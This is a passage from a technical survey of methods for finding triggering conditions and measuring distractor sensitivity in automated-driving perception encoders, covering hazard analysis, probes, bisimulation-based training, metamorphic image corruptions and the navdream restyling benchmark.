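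The analyst pairs each property of an object with each stage of perception and assumes the worst case for each pair. A carton made of very dark material, for instance, gets the strongest negative mark for the intensity of the reflected laser signal. The analyst uses these marks to list possible triggering conditions, taking into account that most get worse with distance, and then ranks the conditions by how likely the worst case is and how critical the resulting failure would be. The resulting prioritised list describes conditions in words, such as "water droplets cover the camera", and doesn't specify how many droplets would cause a failure.

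The researchers applied the method to a road sweeper that drives itself at low speed on sites such as campuses. They identified 87 potential triggering conditions and staged 20 of them on a campus road. Fifteen changed the sweeper's behaviour:

- Two led to near-collisions in which a safety driver had to intervene.
- Six led to risky behaviour after a wrong classification. When a pedestrian was squatting, riding a skateboard or half hidden behind traffic barrels, the camera failed to recognise a person and the lidar reported a static obstacle, so the sweeper steered around the pedestrian instead of stopping.
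- Five made the sweeper hesitate to brake for a pedestrian.
- Two caused unintended behaviour without a hazard. One of these was a billboard with a picture of a person.

These results show that the method can find real triggers before they cause an accident. They do not give a success rate for the full list, because the researchers chose the 20 conditions as typical examples, and they do not show how many triggers the list missed. Failures were also easy to trigger in the sweeper because it did not combine its camera and lidar data.

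The analysis is weakest for the learned part of the system. Xing and colleagues consider it impractical to analyze the recognition algorithm theoretically, so they assume that recognition fails mainly when features of the target are missing or altered. This assumption works for a pedestrian behind a traffic sign, but an analyst who relies on it has no reason to look for a cyclist whom the detector misses in plain view because the road has no painted cycle lane.

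### Searching in recorded data

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) starts from recorded results and looks for scenes that do not fit the experts' explanation. The test vehicle carried four lidars on its roof, and a neural network used their data to detect cars, mostly on European highways.

Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which, with a table of probabilities for each condition. They assumed that the chance of missing a car depends on whether another object hides it, whether it lies partly outside the field of view and whether the road reflects the laser. Reflection depends on wetness and illumination, which both depend on the weather. The probabilities are frequencies from the recordings. For example, the probability of missing a largely hidden car is the fraction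 of such cars in the data that the detector missed.

The algorithm then checks recordings that were not used to fill in the tables. For each detected or missed car, it looks up the network's probability for that result and calculates a p-value, the share of the original cases that were at least as improbable. By chance, about 5% of cars should have a p-value below 5%. If the share in a scene is higher, the algorithm flags the scene and the experts examine it. When they suspect a new condition, they add it to the network and repeat the test. A drop in flagged scenes suggests that the condition explains some of the improbable results.

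Adding traffic density, which the experts had left out, cut the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter for missed cars and by about half for hidden cars. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving made the fit worse, so the experts rejected that factor. They could not tell whether urban roads differ from highways, because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads.

The discovery also changed an earlier estimate. Dense traffic hides more cars and separately makes misses more likely, so a simple comparison of hidden and visible cars mixes the two effects. Adee separated them with the formula

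P(miss | do(hidden)) = Σₜ P(miss | hidden, t) P(t)

which averages the miss rate for hidden cars over all traffic densities t, weighted by how common each density is in the data as a whole. The notation do(hidden) stands for the effect of hiding a car while leaving the traffic unchanged. In one 20-by-10-metre area, roughly 50 to 70 metres from the vehicle, the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden car rose from 0.79 to 0.95. A developer with an acceptance limit of 0.8 would have passed the system on the lower figure.

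This method can find only triggers that appear in the recordings. Rain seemed to increase misses only slightly, and Adee suggests that the recordings contained only light rain. The experts also have to recognise what the flagged scenes have in common.

### Starting from the hazard or from a generated scenario

An analyst can also begin with what the vehicle might do wrong and work backwards. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how each control action could be unsafe, such as by coming at the wrong time or not at all. For a highway chauffeur, a Level 3 system that keeps and changes lanes while a driver stands ready to take over, one unsafe action is moving into an occupied lane. The analyst then looks for events that could make the lane appear free, such as glare at a particular bend on an otherwise clear day. Engineers can write test scenarios from the resulting set of vehicle-level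 hazards, each listed with possible triggers and countermeasures.

Unlike a list of difficult sensor conditions, this connects every trigger to a possible accident. Xing and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used STPA to identify 16 hazardous events for their sweeper, then tested their triggering conditions within two of them: failing to avoid an obstacle and failing to brake for a pedestrian.

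STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, most of them ordinary. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models to concentrate on rare ones. One model receives the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and writes a scenario. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can refine it, and a simulator runs the result. Depending on the scores, the program then generates either similar scenarios or deliberately different ones. It groups the scenarios by score and description to identify weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. The process runs on a laptop. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander report that it found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods in simulation.

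Their scenarios place obstacles, waypoints and goals, which suits testing a navigation system. To test a perception encoder, the simulator would also have to reproduce what the camera records. If the simulator does not model lens flare, it will not reveal a flare problem, however many scenarios with flashing lights a language model describes. Language models also learn from what people have written, so they are likely to propose conditions that people already have words for.

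### Flashing emergency lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) at Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine found that a parked car with flashing emergency lights can disrupt object detectors even on a clear night and a dry road. They fitted a white Honda Civic with blue and red lights and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the rest. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame.

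With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, three of them repeatedly fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. A system with a detection threshold of 0.5 would lose the car in the worst frames and find it again in others. Adding software that tracks objects across frames did not solve the problem. The effect also appeared with several other cameras, and it occurred mainly in the dark.

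The researchers attribute the drops to flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the brightness of the car in the image as the lights flash. Existing flare-removal programs improved standard measures of image quality but did not improve detection much, so a tester who judged them by image quality would have overestimated how much they help detection.

Feldman and colleagues began their study because of 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Their experiment cannot explain those crashes, as they acknowledge, because they had no access to Tesla's detectors. Investigators had also identified driver distraction as a primary cause. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights under certain circumstances. Flashing lights are therefore a potential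 triggering condition that any developer should test on the actual vehicle.

A general entry such as "bright light at night" might not have led to this discovery. In the road-sweeper tests, a streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night had no effect. The sweeper was a different system, but a streetlamp also shines steadily, whereas emergency lights flash. The encoder should not simply ignore the flashing, because the vehicle may have to slow down or give way.

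### Why the list cannot be proved complete

Even with a complete list of important conditions, testing every combination would be hard. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A single computer would need almost two years to simulate them all at one minute each.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so the tests have to include 760 value pairs. Since each test includes 190 of them at once, eight well-chosen tests are enough. But a failure that needs three conditions can go unnoticed, as the motorway example shows:

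| Low sun | Wet road | Stopped car ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Nothing to hit |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stops with 19 m to spare |
| No | No | No | Nothing to hit |

These four tests include every pair of values for the three conditions, and the car passes all of them. With all three conditions present, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 40 km/h. Testing every combination of values for each group of three conditions would reveal this failure, but with twenty conditions there are 9,120 such combinations to cover, and failures that need four conditions could still remain. Yes-or-no conditions also hide differences of degree. For example, the sun may be harmless at five degrees above the horizon but not at two.

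More tests of this kind cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the list. If the list omits flashing lights, a developer could run all 1,048,576 combinations without testing them. To prove the list complete, the developer would have to show that no unlisted condition can cause a failure. Adee accepts that completeness remains hard to argue even when the experts are satisfied and few unexplained scenes remain. ISO 21448 therefore has a separate clause on unknown scenarios, for which the developer has to estimate the remaining risk statistically.

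### Triggers that have no name

The conditions that trigger failures are harder to find for a learned encoder than for a hand-written rule. An engineer can read a rule that looks for red octagons and work out that a faded stop sign will cause trouble, but nobody can read an encoder this way. A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, the resolution of the Tesla camera in the emergency-light study, consists of about 3.7 million numbers, and the encoder may fail on any set of such images. These sets need not match the categories that people find useful, such as "glare" and "rain". For example, invisible noise made YOLOv4 mistake a sign for a traffic light.

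A named category can also be too broad. Suppose an encoder fails in 90% of scenes where brake lights reflect off wet lane markings at a certain angle, and one in a thousand wet-road scenes is like this. If the encoder never fails on other wet roads, its failure rate for "wet road" is 0.09%. A test of 299 randomly chosen wet-road scenes would show no failure about three times out of four, and the developer would mark wet roads as covered.

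In other cases, people may examine the failures and find no pattern. Adee's experts attributed 29 of the scenes flagged for missed cars to chance and suggested a new trigger for only slightly more. Some of the 29 were probably due to chance, but Adee notes that they might also contain a trigger the experts did not recognise.

The list also becomes more outdated with every software update. Retraining changes the encoder's weights, and a version that no longer fails on wet lane markings may fail on something the previous version handled well. Developers can reuse the old list as regression tests to check that known failures have not returned, but they have to search again for new ones.

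## Measuring what the encoder's representation retains

An unidentified triggering condition may affect the encoder's features before it causes a failure. If the features change when only a shadow changes, the planner could react to the shadow, even if it has driven correctly in every test so far. A tester can look for such effects by comparing the features of paired scenes that differ only in the distractor, training a small classifier to recover the distractor from the features, or altering the features and observing the output.

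### Distances between paired scenes

For the simplest measurement, the tester needs two pairs of images. One pair shows a street with and without a tree shadow, and the other shows the same street with and without a pedestrian at the kerb. Since feature values have no natural unit, the tester compares the two distances:

R = ‖Φ(g(x)) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(c(x)) − Φ(x)‖

Here g adds the shadow and c adds the pedestrian. If R is 0.1, the shadow moves the features a tenth as far as the pedestrian does. If R is above 1, the shadow moves them farther than the pedestrian does.

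Multiplying every feature by the same factor leaves R unchanged, but rescaling a single feature changes it. Suppose the shadow changes feature A by 1 and the pedestrian changes feature B by 4, so R is 0.25. If an engineer multiplies A by ten and adjusts the next layer to compensate, R rises to 2.5 while the vehicle drives exactly as before. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over ordinary driving removes this effect.

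A difference in size also distorts R. On a feature grid with 6,000 positions, a shadow might cover 1,200 and a distant pedestrian six. Even if each affected position changes by the same amount, R is √(1,200/6), or about 14. The tester should therefore also compare the average change per affected position.

The same measurement can check that an encoder responds to relevant changes. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, placed single obstacles around an agent in a 15-by-15 grid world and mapped how much each one changed the features. An encoder trained to infer the action between two consecutive frames responded only to obstacles directly beside the agent. A version trained over a longer time horizon also responded to more distant ones. For a vehicle, the tester could insert a pedestrian at 5, 10, 20 and 40 metres and find the distance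 at which doing so no longer changes the features.

A small feature distance is desirable only if the change is irrelevant to every task that uses the encoder. Mendez, Vowels and Bowden (2021), in *Improving Robot Localisation by Ignoring Visual Distraction*, pasted cars into photographs and trained an encoder to give the same features with and without them. They then trained a second network to locate a vehicle from these features on one floor of a multi-storey car park, and tested it on another floor with the same structure but different parked cars. Median errors on three runs were 6.9, 7.4 and 12.5 metres, compared with 8.7, 8.7 and 13.7 metres for the same design without the training to ignore cars. Parked cars are distractors for a system that locates itself by the building, but an encoder that ignores cars would be dangerous if it also had to detect one reversing out of a bay.

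### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains to predict a chosen property from the encoder's features while the encoder's weights stay fixed. If the probe can predict from the features alone whether the road was in shadow, the features contain information about the shadow.

Yamada and colleagues probed encoders for a simulated walking robot with unrelated videos playing behind it. They trained some encoders on general objectives, such as reconstructing the image, and others on rewards or demonstrated actions from earlier tasks, an approach they call task-induced representation learning. A probe identified the background video perfectly from the general encoders' representations, but not reliably from the task-induced ones. A second probe recovered the robot's joint positions more accurately from the task-induced representations than from the general ones.

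Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, used a finer measure than accuracy. They collected 100,000 steps of simulated robot control with 20 backgrounds that the encoders had not seen in training. On 80,000 of these steps, they trained a three-layer network to name the background from the features. On the rest, they calculated the cross-entropy

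CE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln q(bᵢ | Φ(xᵢ))

where q is the probability that the probe gives to the true background bᵢ. A probe that learns nothing and gives each background a probability of 1/20 scores ln 20, or about 3.0. A lower score means that the features contain more distractor information. If the backgrounds are equally common, ln 20 − CE is a lower bound on that information, so a score of 1.0 would indicate at least 2.0 units out of a possible 3.0.

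Because a probe gives only a lower bound on what the encoder retains, a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random, and their signs match exactly when a shadow is present. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the features cannot separate images with a shadow from those without, since neither feature is informative alone. A small network with a hidden layer can learn to compare the signs and separate the images perfectly. A tester should therefore try stronger probes and check that each one works on an encoder known to retain the distractor. Yamada and colleagues had such a check, because the same kind of probe succeeded on their general encoders.

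A successful probe can also mislead. If all the rainy recordings come from one district, a probe for rain may be detecting that district's buildings instead. The tester has to train the probe on some streets and evaluate it on others, using recordings of each street in both rain and dry weather.

### Whether the planner uses the information

Features can contain information that has no effect on driving. For example, a toy planner might receive two features, z₁, which gives a cyclist's sideways position, and z₂, which indicates whether there is a shadow. If the planned sideways shift is 0.5z₁, a probe can recover the shadow from z₂ without error even though the planner doesn't use z₂.

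The reward-sequence study contains a real example of this gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared encoders trained to predict future rewards with encoders trained on how the images change over time. The two retained almost the same amount of background information, but agents with the reward-trained encoders performed better against unseen backgrounds on both tasks tested. Ranking the encoders by distractor information alone would not have predicted this result. The reward-trained encoders also retained more information about the robot itself, which may explain the difference.

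To find out whether a planner uses a distractor, the tester can intervene on the features. Let z₀ be the features of a street without a shadow and z the features of the same street with one. The tester averages the difference between such pairs over many streets and scales the result to length one, which gives a direction w associated with shadows. The altered features are

z* = z + [w · (z₀ − z)] w

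The tester resets the shadow component of z to its value in the unshadowed scene, leaves the rest of z unchanged, and feeds the result, z*, to the planning head. If the shadow shifted the path by 0.6 metres and z* shifts it by only 0.1 metres, the shadow component accounts for most of the effect. As a control, the tester also changes z by the same amount in a random direction. If this moves the path as much as the reset did, the planner is sensitive to any disturbance of its features, and the result is little evidence about shadows.

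Guo and colleagues' audit of the planner SparseDrive deleted whole objects to measure directly what the planner uses. A feature component is harder to isolate than an object. Shadows and pedestrians may both be common on sunny pavements, so w can carry information about people as well as shadows, and resetting it might hide a pedestrian. Resetting w may also produce a combination of features that no real image produces. Even if the path does not move after the reset, the planner may still be using a second copy of the shadow information elsewhere in the features.

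### Encoders trained to discard distractors

Some researchers have tried to remove distractors during training instead of looking for them afterwards. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Bisimulation gives it a formal definition of relevance: two states are equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures. For a fixed way of driving, the bisimulation distance between states s and s′ is

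d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γW(P(s), P(s′))

The first term is the difference between the immediate rewards. P(s) is the probability distribution over the states that can follow s. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d itself to measure that distance, so the definition is recursive and d includes differences at all future steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later differences.

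Two scenes of the same empty road, one with a red billboard and one with a blue billboard, have equal rewards, and their next states also differ only in the billboard. The distance d between the scenes therefore satisfies d = 0 + γd, which is possible only if d = 0. Training pushes the distance between their features towards d, so the encoder learns to give the two scenes the same features.

Suppose the vehicle would hit a pedestrian in ten steps on one road, for a penalty of 100 points, and would hit nothing on the other. Ignoring everything after the collision, the distance between the two starting states is γ¹⁰ × 100, or about 35 if γ is 0.9. If the collision is 50 steps away, the distance falls to about 0.5. At ten steps per second and 50 km/h, 50 steps cover about 69 metres, so training with this γ does little to make the encoder represent a pedestrian that far ahead.

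In practice, the program has to learn P from images, so the background can affect what it learns. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that the next image depends on how the background moves as well as on the robot. They instead train the features to predict the distribution of rewards that follows a fixed sequence of actions. That distribution is the same whatever is playing in the background.

They also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by relying on features that predict T steps of rewards perfectly: 2γᵀr̄/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r̄ bounds the size of a single reward. With a common γ of 0.99 and the five steps used in their main method, the limit is about 190r̄. The best and worst possible totals differ by only 200r̄, so the limit is barely below the largest possible loss.

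### Results from 2022 to 2025

The standard benchmark trains agents to control simulated robots with moving videos in the background, then tests them with new videos. Wang, Yang and colleagues averaged the reward over six such tasks. After training with two backgrounds, their original reward-sequence method scored 649 and an enhanced version scored 680. DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted copies of each image, scored 566. An earlier bisimulation method scored 186, and a standard algorithm with no special treatment of distractors scored 191. With only one training background, DrQ scored 499 and the two reward-sequence methods scored 454 and 439, so a method designed to discard backgrounds may need to be trained with more than one.

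Yamada and colleagues also tested driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on a map with 300 vehicles and 200 pedestrians. They trained encoders on data from crossing intersections and turning left and right, then fixed the encoders' weights and trained an agent to drive a longer route through an unseen part of the map. Across their four test environments, agents learned up to twice as efficiently with task-induced encoders as with general ones. They also visualized which pixels affected the encoders' features. The visualizations highlighted other cars for a task-induced encoder, and scattered details such as buildings and trees for the general ones. They show what the encoder responds to, but not whether the driving agent uses it.

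Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained features to predict the agent's sequence of actions, on the theory that the parts of an image which follow the controls are the ones that matter. They tested the method, SAR, on a simulated ring highway with changing weather. Five cameras covered 300 degrees, and an episode ended after 1,000 steps or when the car crashed or left the road. The best results, averaged over three training runs, were:

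| Method | Distance driven | Episodes that lasted all 1,000 steps | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 219 m | 30% | 4,023 |
| CURL, which trains the encoder to match altered copies of an image | 173 m | 14% | 4,311 |
| DrQ | 158 m | 21% | 3,313 |
| Reward-sequence method | 116 m | 8% | 3,898 |

SAR drove furthest, but 70% of its episodes still ended early. Its crash intensity was higher than DrQ's, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the longer distance. Dividing intensity by distance gives about 18 per metre for SAR and 21 for DrQ, which supports their explanation if the figures are totals per episode. The reward-sequence method's good results with robots in front of videos did not carry over to driving, where it covered the least distance. The scores depend on both perception and the driving agent's skill, so they cannot show how much of SAR's lead came from ignoring distractors.

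Rudolph and colleagues train their encoder without rewards. They replace the difference in rewards in the bisimulation formula with a difference in the features that reveal which action the agent took. After the encoder was trained on random movements, agents using it learned to reach a goal in a simulated maze faster than agents using the alternatives, and the gap widened when videos played in the background.

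*MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why many agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings struggle with moving backgrounds. One part of the training objective rewards features for containing as much of the image as possible. Another penalises information that could not be predicted from the previous features and action. The two parts are compatible in a static scene, where most changes result from the agent's action, but they conflict when the background moves. Sun and colleagues dropped image reconstruction, trained the encoder to give similar features for two shifted copies of an image, and gradually put more weight on prediction. They report better results than earlier methods of this type on robot tasks with moving backgrounds.

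These experiments used small encoders in simulation. A planner built on a large pretrained encoder with fixed weights, such as DINOv3, uses features that were not trained on driving rewards. The planner's developer cannot infer from bisimulation what those features discard, so the developer has to measure it.

### Pedestrians who rarely affect the reward

An encoder trained on rewards keeps information that helps predict them and may discard information that matters for safety. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road in one of 1,000 recorded cases and otherwise walks away. If stepping out leads to a state at a distance of 100 from the empty road, and γ is 0.9, the bisimulation distance between "pedestrian at the kerb" and "empty road" is 0.9 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.09. A difference in speed that changes the current reward by 0.1 adds more to the distance than the pedestrian does. An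 encoder with limited capacity could therefore give both states the same representation and still fit its training data well.

The reward in Yamada and colleagues' CARLA test shows how this could happen. At each step, the agent earned up to one point each for its speed, position on the road and angle. A collision subtracted 0.0001 times its intensity, so an impact of intensity 1,000 directly subtracted 0.1 points. The 200 pedestrians on the map affected the reward mainly through collisions. The researchers did not test whether the features retained information about pedestrians. They warn that if an encoder can predict future rewards without some relevant feature, it will not capture that feature. They also found that training on value prediction or bisimulation could transfer less well than learning a policy. Imitation does not remove the problem, because a pedestrian who never made the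 recorded driver brake does not help to predict the driver's actions.

This is a form of excessive invariance, and an encoder that has it would score well on a test that used only billboards and shadows. A direct way to look for it is to train and test a probe for pedestrians at the kerb on scenes in which they did not affect the driving.

### Other cars are not background

Methods based on actions have a different weakness. Liang and colleagues assume that the background does not move in step with the agent's actions, which holds for a video playing behind a robot but not for the view from a moving car. When the car steers left, buildings and billboards shift right in the camera image, whereas another car changes lanes when its own driver decides to. A signal that favours whatever moves in step with the steering could therefore favour a billboard over the other car.

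In *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022), Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information: things the agent controls, things outside its control that affect the reward, and distractors. They prove that an encoder can maximise the action-based part of their objective by keeping only what the agent controls. A separate reward-prediction term has to make the encoder keep anything else that matters, including other traffic.

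Some of their tests placed a recording of a similar robot behind the controlled one. They did this to imitate scenes with objects that look controllable but are not, and gave other cars on a road as an example. Their features matched the simulator's true state about 20% better than the best competing method's. However, the recorded robot could never touch the controlled one, whereas another car can brake or cut in. A driving encoder that treated other cars as distractors, as this benchmark treats the second robot, would discard the objects it most needs to track.

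### Choosing the next test

Feature measurements are most useful for deciding where to look. An earlier example described a detector that might recognise cyclists by the painted cycle lane. The tester can examine that suspicion before recording any new drives:

| Measurement | Suspicion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the paint, and resetting its component lowers the confidence for cyclists | The detector relies on the paint | Cyclists on unpainted streets, and painted lanes without cyclists |
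| A probe recovers the paint, but resetting its component changes nothing | The detector may not use the paint, or may use another copy of the information | A smaller set of the same scenes |
| The probe fails | The paint is absent from the features, or the probe is too weak | A stronger probe and paired feature distances |
| Adding a cyclist hardly moves the features | The encoder may be discarding cyclists | Cyclists at several distances, scored on the object list |

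The tester can also look for unidentified triggers. A program can search recorded drives for pairs of frames that have the same labelled objects in nearly the same places but very different features. An analyst then examines the pairs whose features differ most for a common cause, such as a reflection, and designs a controlled test for it. Like Adee's search, this one can find only what the recordings contain, and large feature differences may be harmless.

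No formula converts a feature distance or a probe score into a number of missed pedestrians per million kilometres. A developer who finds no dependence on shadows still has to test the vehicle in shadows, though perhaps with fewer trials than for a distractor that changed the vehicle's plan. Whenever the encoder is retrained, the tester also has to retrain the probes and recalculate the directions.

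## Testing with controlled changes to the sensor data

Measurements inside the encoder may suggest that a detector relies on shadows or painted cycle lanes, but the tester still has to find out whether this causes errors. The most direct experiment is to change only the suspected distractor in a recorded scene and run the model again. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes it as an answer to the oracle problem, the difficulty of testing a program when the correct output is hard to define. The tester only needs to know how the outputs for the original and changed scenes should relate.

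*TigAug* (2025) states two such relations for traffic-light detectors. Let m(i) be the lights that the detector reports in image i, and let τ be a change to the image. If τ adds weather or a camera effect, the report should stay the same:

m(τ(i)) = m(i)

If τ changes the light itself, for instance from red to green, the report should change in the same way:

m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i))

The first relation is an invariance requirement and the second is a sensitivity requirement, so a detector that ignores colour altogether fails the second.

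Neither relation needs a new label. If the original recording has labels, the tester should still compare both outputs with those labels to catch lights that the detector misses in both images. The labels remain correct only if the change left every road user and lane in place.

### Corrupting pixels and laser points

The cheapest method applies a formula to the pixel values. Researchers call the result a synthetic corruption. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, add fog to an image I with

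I′ = (1 − α)I + 255αM

where M is a smooth random pattern with values between 0 and 1, and the opacity α lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Every object keeps its exact position and outline, so the old labels still apply. But the formula contains no distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard physical model is

I′ = I·e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

where d is the distance to the object shown at that pixel, β the density of the fog and A its brightness. The two formulas leave very different amounts of contrast between a pedestrian and the surroundings. This comparison uses an opacity of 0.6 and fog with a visibility of about 100 metres (β = 0.03 per metre):

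| Distance to pedestrian | Contrast left by the pixel formula | Contrast left by the physical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 40% | 74% |
| 40 m | 40% | 30% |
| 80 m | 40% | 9% |

The pixel formula obscures near pedestrians too much and distant ones far too little, so a detector could pass this test and still fail in real fog at the distances where early detection matters.

Some corruptions also remove information. Mammen and colleagues imitate motion blur by averaging each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line of 15 to 34 pixels. The pedestrian at 100 metres in an earlier example was 10 pixels wide, so even the weakest blur smears them over more than twice that width. The lens-occlusion test replaces two to four ellipses with a heavily blurred version of the image. If an ellipse covers the only pedestrian, it is a degradation rather than a distractor, so the tester can't demand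 an unchanged output.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi et al., 2025) altered lidar data by removing points, stretching the point cloud unevenly, deforming parts of it and adding stray points. Removing points at random thins out near and far objects equally, but fog weakens the signal from far objects more. The laser pulse crosses the distance d twice, so its strength is multiplied by e^(−2βd). In the fog from the table, that leaves 55% of the signal at 10 metres and 9% at 40 metres. A test of a system that combines sensors should also apply the same weather to all of them. Otherwise the model can rely on clear-day lidar data that it would not have in real fog.

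### Physical models of fog and rain

A physical model needs the distance to every visible surface, which the tester can get from lidar or a stereo camera. But it expresses the strength of the change in physical units, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour, so the tester can compare it directly with the limits in the requirement.

These models also introduce other distortions. An error in the distance map along a pedestrian's outline leaves a bright or dark halo that the detector might use as a cue. The fog formula assumes even daylight and uniform fog, so it leaves out the glow around headlights at night. A program can simulate rain streaks and drops on the lens fairly well, but a wet road is harder because it reflects lamps and buildings that may be outside the image.

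### Repainting the scene with a generator

An image generator can produce the wet road, grey sky and splashes together from a short text description. Most current tests of this kind use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the original image and then removes it step by step, guided by the text. The result can look much more like rain than the output of a pixel formula, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that a kerb or a pedestrian stays in place. Adding more noise allows larger changes to both the weather and the road. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) keeps the transformation strength low, at 0.2.

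*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to control a diffusion model that edits images from a driving simulator. The model either followed an editing instruction, repainted everything around the road, or repainted around the road and then refined the whole image. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method, and repainting around the road worked best. In the invalid images, the model might have widened the road, bent it or added a junction. A filter removed many of these images by using a second network to mark the road in the original and new images, then rejecting pairs in which the marked areas overlapped too little.

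A diffusion model takes seconds per image and may render consecutive frames differently, so the researchers trained a faster network on its valid outputs and placed it between the simulated camera and the driving model to make closed-loop tests possible. In 108 simulations with varied conditions, four lane-keeping models failed 600 times in total, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions. In a second simulator, a more complex urban driving system ran 25 red lights and had three collisions when tested with this method. These counts show that tests using only built-in weather options miss many failures, but they don't indicate how often a vehicle would encounter the conditions that caused them.

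### Billboards, posters and swapped backgrounds

The repainting method of Baresi and colleagues also works as a background test, since it can move the same road from a forest to a coast. Their mask protects only the road, which is enough for testing a lane-keeping model, but the repainting would also remove a pedestrian on the pavement. A mask for testing an object detector has to protect road users, signs, traffic lights and the shadows where feet and tyres touch the ground.

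Testers can use the same technique to check the suspected link between cyclists and painted cycle lanes without new recordings, by erasing the paint under recorded cyclists and adding it to empty streets.

An inserted billboard needs more controls, because the detector may react to the edges of the insertion and not to the picture. The following set of scenes, an illustration, separates the possible causes:

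| Added at the roadside | Correct output | What a wrong output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank board | No pedestrian | The detector reacts to the board or to traces of the editing |
| Board with a landscape | No pedestrian | It reacts to detailed pictures in general |
| Board with a life-size person | No pedestrian | It cannot tell a picture from a person |
| Real pedestrian, copied from another recording | Pedestrian | It may reject anything inserted, so the passes above mean little |

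The board must not cover a labelled object, and its size and angle must change correctly as the vehicle approaches. This is easier to achieve in a three-dimensional scene than in separate images. *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from recorded drives, and an editor can then add objects, signage, cracks in the road or weather. In the published examples, an object detector missed objects that it had recognised before the edits. These failures were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

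A reflection added to the sensor data should follow the geometry of the mirror. If a pedestrian is two metres in front of a shop window, the reflection appears two metres behind the glass, faces the other way and moves when the pedestrian moves. After adding the reflection, the tester checks that the detector still reports one pedestrian. On a wet road, the detector should not report the reflection of a car's rear lights as a second car.

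### The navdream benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published their repainted drives as a benchmark called navdream. They describe a driving scene S by its appearance A and geometry G, and write

P(S) = P(A | G) P(G)

Rainy recordings from other streets change both G and A, whereas navdream changes only A. The researchers took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of real drives that leaves out trivial situations such as standing still, and used the image generator Flux to repaint each in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, dawn, dusk, dappled light, vintage photograph, video-game graphics, motion blur and digital noise. With three cameras per scene, this produced 69,120 images and took about 960 hours of GPU time, or 50 seconds per image.

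The planners receive a score for each scene:

score = (product of penalty factors) × (weighted average of quality measures)

The penalty factors cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. A factor of zero makes the whole score zero. The quality measures cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. The program ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene.

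Wang and colleagues tested three planners that work in different ways. LTF calculates one path directly, DiffusionDrive refines noisy candidate paths, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. Each came in three versions: the original, one trained additionally on five of the ten styles, and one with the general-purpose image encoder DINOv3, whose weights stayed frozen while the rest of the planner learned to drive. The final test used only the other five styles, on scenes set aside from the additional training. The table gives the score on original images, the score on restyled images and the relative loss:

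| Planner | Original version | Trained on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (0.7%) |

Training on some styles improved performance on others, but less than using the frozen encoder did. The original planners also failed in different ways. LTF's collision measure fell from 97.8 to 94.7, so its distance from a perfect 100 more than doubled. GTRS-Dense's largest drops were in one of the comfort measures, from 44.8 to 38.7, and in progress, from 81.8 to 75.9. In one restyled scene, it planned to nearly stop.

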